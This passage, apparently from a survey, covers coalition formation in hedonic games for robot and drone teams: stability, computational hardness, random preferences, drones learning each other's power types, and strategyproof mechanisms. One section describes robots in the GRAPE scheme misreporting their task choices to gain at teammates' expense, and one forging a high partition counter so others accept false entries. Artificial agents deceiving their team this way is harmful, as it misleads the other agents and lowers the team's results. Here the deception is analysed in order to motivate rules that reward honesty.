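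The guarantee no longer holds when agents can also have maximum group sizes. Darmann and colleagues show that for any number of agents from two upwards, there is a case with no Nash stable assignment, even with a single activity and agents that each accept one unbroken range of group sizes. For example, there may be one task that robot A accepts only alone and robot B accepts only with a partner. A starts work, B joins, A leaves, B leaves because it is now alone, and A starts again.

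### Finding out whether a stable partition exists

Checking in advance whether a set of preferences allows a stable partition can be computationally hard. Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, proved that deciding whether a Nash stable, individually stable or core stable partition exists is NP-complete, even when agents care only about the size of their coalition. Darmann and colleagues explain that these results carry over to games with activities, because if there are as many copies of one activity as there are agents, only group size matters and the two problems are the same.

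A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is a partition, and the computer checks it by comparing each agent's current utility with what the agent would get elsewhere. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many well-known scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

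NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and with anonymous preferences those cases need many tasks. If we fix how many robots each task will have, we can work out which tasks each robot would be content with, then use a standard matching algorithm to check whether the robots can fill all the places. Trying every possible list of team sizes therefore determines whether any assignment leaves every robot content. A laptop could check all 176,851 lists for 100 robots and three tasks, including those with idle robots, but for 20 tasks there are about $3\times10^{22}$ lists.

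Simplifying agents' preferences doesn't always make the problem easier. *Complexity of Hedonic Games with Dichotomous Preferences* (2016) covers agents that only accept or reject each group size. For these agents, deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is still NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find an individually stable one.

Limited communication can make the problem harder. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (Igarashi, Peters and Elkind, 2016) studies groups whose members must form a connected part of a network, like robots that pass messages through teammates. If only one group can do each activity, deciding whether a Nash stable assignment exists is NP-hard, even when the network is a simple chain. It is also hard when the network consists of small separate clusters, because the clusters compete for the same activities. A 2017 paper with the same title proves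 similar results for individual and core stability, with clusters of at most three agents. The 2016 paper also shows that the problem becomes manageable when there are few activities, and that stable assignments are easy to find if several groups can do the same activity and the network has no loops.

### Robots that care who their partners are

In an additively separable game, an agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to its partners. Suppose any two agents assign each other the same value, and let $\Phi$ be the sum of these values over all pairs that share a coalition, counting each pair once. Then $\Phi$ is a potential, as shown in the first section, so profitable moves end at a Nash stable partition. Global utility counts each pair twice and equals $2\Phi$, so the best partition for the team is also Nash stable.

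Although a stable partition always exists, finding one can be intractable. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, showed that the problem is PLS-complete. PLS ("polynomial local search") covers problems where the goal is a solution that no small change can improve, and where a computer can quickly find an improving change or confirm that there is none. In a hedonic game with mutual values, a small change is a move by one agent, so such a solution is a Nash stable partition. Each step is easy, but there may be an enormous number of them. A fast method for one PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others, and researchers believe none exists. The result applies to every method of finding a stable partition, including those that don't let the agents move one at a time.

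A related problem is assigning drones to radio channels. Suppose the interference between any two drones is the same in both directions, and each drone wants as little interference as possible. Finding a stable assignment is PLS-complete even with only two channels, as Gairing and Savani note for an equivalent game in which players choose between two political parties. With unlimited channels the problem would be trivial, because every drone could have its own.

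Gairing and Savani's proof turns the two-party game into a hedonic game by adding two special players. The other players value each special player so highly that they always join one of them, and the special players dislike each other so much that they never share a coalition. Every stable partition therefore has exactly two coalitions. Any fast method for finding stable partitions would then also solve the two-party game.

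The hard cases arise only when the values differ greatly in size. If 100 robots assign each other whole numbers between −10 and 10, $\Phi$ lies between −49,500 and 49,500. Every profitable move raises it by at least 1, so the robots stop after at most 99,000 moves. A designer can therefore avoid the problem by rounding the values to a small range of whole numbers.

Another way to avoid this difficulty is to let a robot's current partners stop it from leaving. Suppose all the robots start alone. A robot joins a coalition only if it gains, so it must place a positive value on at least one member. Because values are mutual, neither of the two would then let the other leave. Each robot therefore moves at most once, and $n$ robots need at most $n-1$ moves. However, robots can get stuck with partners that were merely the best available when they joined. Gairing and Savani proved that if members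 can veto newcomers instead of departures, finding a stable partition, called individually stable, is still PLS-complete.

*Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) shows that finding a Nash stable partition remains PLS-complete even when all communication goes through one central agent. Every coalition of two or more agents must then include the central agent, so a partition is determined by which agents join that agent's coalition.

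### What happens when the values are random

When values are not mutual, a stable partition may not exist. Bullinger and Kraiczy drew all the values at random between −1 and 1 and found that the chance that a Nash stable partition exists tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

To see why, consider a partition with $k$ coalitions. The chance that a given agent is already in the one it likes best is about $1/k$, so the chance that all $n$ agents are is about $1/k^n$. There are roughly $k^n/k!$ such partitions, so the large number of partitions nearly makes up for the tiny chance that any one of them is stable. But agents can also leave to be alone, and with probability $1/2^k$ an agent would lose by being in any of the $k$ coalitions. For a partition in which nobody is alone, Bullinger and Kraiczy therefore get

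$$P(\text{Nash stable})\le\left(\frac{1-2^{-k}}{k}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying this by the number of partitions and summing over all $k$ gives a chance of at most 3% that 20 agents have a stable partition of this kind. For 100 agents, the chance is less than 0.1%. Bullinger and Kraiczy use a similar argument for partitions in which some agents are alone.

The result changes if the average value is positive. With values between −0.5 and 1, for example, almost every member of a large coalition gets a positive total value from it. Putting all the agents in one coalition is then Nash stable with high probability, since an agent's only alternative is to be alone. A single coalition is of little use for dividing a team among tasks.

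Bullinger and Kraiczy's algorithm for individual stability produces more useful groups. It first forms small groups in which every agent values every other at 0.5 or more, then merges 20 of these at a time and adds the leftover agents. The resulting coalitions are large enough that at least one member almost certainly objects to any given outsider. But the proof only works with more than $10^{100{,}000}$ agents, because its upper bound on the chance that two groups are unsuitable for merging doesn't fall below 100% until then. The algorithm may work with far fewer.

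### Drones that don't know each other's power

In most of the games so far, an agent can calculate its utility for any coalition it might join. *Distributed Cooperation Under Uncertainty in Drone-Based Wireless Networks* (Mittal, Maghsudi and Hossain, 2020) studies a case in which it can't. Drones hover over a city as radio base stations, each with its own users and channels. The drones in a coalition pool their channels and power and can serve each other's users, which helps when a building blocks the signal between a user and their own drone. In the model, drones can also transfer power to each other by radio without losses.

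A drone's available power varies, for instance because it harvests energy from its surroundings. The probability distribution of that power is the drone's type. One set of tests used two types, with average power of 12 and 18 units and a standard deviation of 3. Each drone knows its own type and the list of possible types, but not the other drones' types. It keeps a belief about each of the other drones, which is a probability for each possible type.

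To evaluate a coalition, drone $d$ considers every combination of types $\mathbf{t}$ that its partners could have. It weights the data rate it would get in each case by the probability $B(\mathbf{t})$ that it assigns to that combination:

$$\bar{q}_d=\max_{a}\sum_{\mathbf{t}}B(\mathbf{t})\,R_d(\mathbf{t},a).$$

Here $a$ is a way of dividing the coalition's users, channels and power, and $R_d$ is the resulting data rate for drone $d$. Suppose a drone gets a rate of 10 alone. With a partner, it would get 13 if the partner is strong and 8 if the partner is weak. If the drone believes both are equally likely, its expected rate with the partner is 10.5, so it prefers to join. If it believes the partner has a 30% chance of being strong, the expected rate is 9.5, so it stays alone.

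In each round, the drones in a coalition tell each other their current power. Each drone uses these readings to estimate the mean and variance of every partner's power. For each partner, it then finds the type closest to these estimates by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Its new belief that a partner is of a given type is the fraction of rounds so far in which that type was the closest match.

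When all the types have the same standard deviation, as in these tests, this means choosing the type with the nearest average. With averages of 12 and 18, the dividing line is 15. A single reading from a weak drone is above 15 about 16% of the time, but the average of nine readings is only about 0.1% of the time. Mistakes in early rounds remain in the belief but count for less with each round.

Drones learn only from their partners, so the drone that stays alone because it gives its possible partner a 30% chance of being strong may never discover that the partner is strong. Mittal and colleagues therefore start with a few rounds in which all the drones form one coalition. A central controller orders them to do so again at random times afterwards, so the method is not fully decentralised.

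In the other rounds, the controller repeatedly picks a drone at random. The drone proposes to join the coalition in which it expects the highest data rate, and may join only if no member expects to lose. Because members can refuse newcomers, the final partition is individually stable as defined in the first section, although Mittal and colleagues call it Nash stable. No drone expects to gain from a move that its new partners would accept, but a drone with a mistaken belief might be wrong about that, and a stable partition can become unstable as beliefs change.

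Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that their procedure always reaches a stable partition. Some games, like the one with three robots that always want company, have no individually stable partition, so the claim can't hold for all preferences. A proof would have to use the way these drones calculate their data rates, and the paper gives no such argument. In the simulations, the drones always settled within 50 iterations.

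Mittal and colleagues tested the procedure on networks of three to six drones, each with three users and three channels. They generated 100 layouts for each network size and ran the procedure 30 times on each. The average data rate was higher than when drones worked alone but lower than the best found by exhaustive search. Cooperation helped most among high-rise buildings, which often block the signal from a user's own drone. Learning was slower and less accurate in a test where the types were harder to tell apart because their distributions overlapped by about 60%.

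These results somewhat overstate the drones' performance. A layout can have several stable partitions, and most of the figures use the one with the highest data rate, which the drones don't always reach. In one example, four drones that knew each other's types formed the best partition 70% of the time and a worse one 30% of the time.

Six drones are also far fewer than a swarm would have. With three types, a drone with five partners has to consider $3^5=243$ combinations of types, but one with 19 partners would have to consider more than a billion. A simpler calculation may be possible because the data rate depends only on the coalition's total power. If the three types have average powers of 12, 18 and 24, the total power of 19 partners can take only 39 values.

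### Robots that mislead each other

GRAPE's designers suggest that robots from different organisations could use the method together if they all have social inhibition. This ensures that a stable partition exists, but it doesn't give the robots a reason to be honest.

The earlier example, in which three robots share rewards of 12 for task 1 and 10 for task 2, shows the problem. When the robots chose honestly in turn, robots 1 and 3 took task 1 and robot 2 took task 2. Suppose instead that robot 1 signs up for task 2, although task 1 would give it more at that moment. Robot 2 then takes task 1 for 12. Robot 3 joins robot 2 because it would get 6 on task 1 and only 5 on task 2. Robot 1 therefore gets 10 instead of the 6 it got by choosing honestly.

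| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robots honest | 6 | 10 | 6 | 22 |
| Robot 1 misleads the others | 10 | 6 | 6 | 22 |
| Robot 1 misleads the others, and its trip to task 2 costs 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

Robot 1 gains 4 points by making one choice that misrepresents its preferences. The result is Nash stable under everyone's true preferences, so no robot will undo it. In the second row, robot 2 loses as many points as robot 1 gains. In the third row, robot 1 is further from task 2 and gains only 1 point, while the team loses 3.

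The other robots cannot detect the deception, because GRAPE's robots don't share their utilities and a robot that chooses task 2 first may simply be closer to it. But the trick can backfire if every organisation tries it. Two robots that both insist on task 2 get 5 each, while the honest robot gets 12.

GRAPE also allows cruder cheating. The robots always adopt the copy of the partition with the highest counter, so a robot could add 1,000 to its counter and make all the others accept its version, including false entries about where they are. Digital signatures could prevent a robot from changing other robots' entries, but not from making a misleading choice of its own. No one can check that another organisation's robots have social inhibition, and a single robot that seeks company could start a chase like the one between robots A and B.

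### Rules that reward honesty

A mechanism is a rule that collects the agents' reported preferences and chooses a partition. It is strategyproof if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, studied how much global utility strategyproof mechanisms can achieve without payments. In a fractional hedonic game, an agent's utility is based on the average of its values for its partners instead of their sum. Their mechanisms are simple and run in polynomial time, and they proved that in most of the cases they studied, no strategyproof mechanism can do substantially better.

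Ensuring that agents report their preferences honestly can greatly reduce global utility. Suppose A gains 100 from being with B, while B loses 1 from being with A, so their total is 99 together and zero apart. If the mechanism puts them together, B must not be able to escape by claiming to lose 1,000, because then it would always make that claim. The mechanism must therefore also put them together when B really would lose 1,000, for a total of −900. If it keeps them apart instead, it misses the gain of 99. Without payments, no truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible total for all such values. One truthful rule is to put two agents together only if both report that they would gain. This never makes an honest agent worse off, but it leaves A and B apart.

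*Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (2025) considers a weaker requirement, that no lie improves an agent's best case or worst case compared with telling the truth. Agents may still gain by lying in particular situations, but they would need to know more about the other agents to find those lies.

Another approach is to change what the mechanism maximises. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, point out that when a mechanism maximises the sum of utilities, agents can get priority by "naming the bigger number". They propose maximising the geometric mean of the utilities instead, which they call Nash welfare (distinct from Nash stability). Suppose two robots must take one task each, and both get utility 12 from task 1 and 10 from task 2. If one robot multiplies its reported utilities by ten, a planner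 that maximises the sum will give it task 1. Under Nash welfare, the two assignments remain tied, because $120\times10=100\times12$. But a robot that lowers its reported utility for task 2 from 10 to 1 would still get task 1, so Nash welfare protects only against a robot multiplying all its utilities by the same factor. Maximising Nash welfare is also NP-hard.

Payments can give independent owners a reason to stay in their coalitions. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, applies the mutual values that he and his colleagues used for phone operators to federated learning, in which participants train a shared AI model without handing over their data. Here each coalition trains its own model. A coordinator sets the payments so that each participant's utility, after its own costs, is the sum of the mutual values it shares with its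 partners. As before, such values guarantee that a Nash stable partition exists. Both members of a pair receive the pair's value, so the coordinator must ensure that twice the sum of the values of all pairs in a coalition never exceeds what the coalition earns after costs.

Hasan compared mutual values with an equal split in five test cases based on a standard set of small images. Under the equal split, three of the five had no Nash stable partition. With mutual values, the participants reached the partition with the highest estimated total value in all five. The method assumes the coordinator already knows what each coalition is worth and what participation costs each member, so the payments give honest participants a reason to stay but don't stop a participant from exaggerating its costs.
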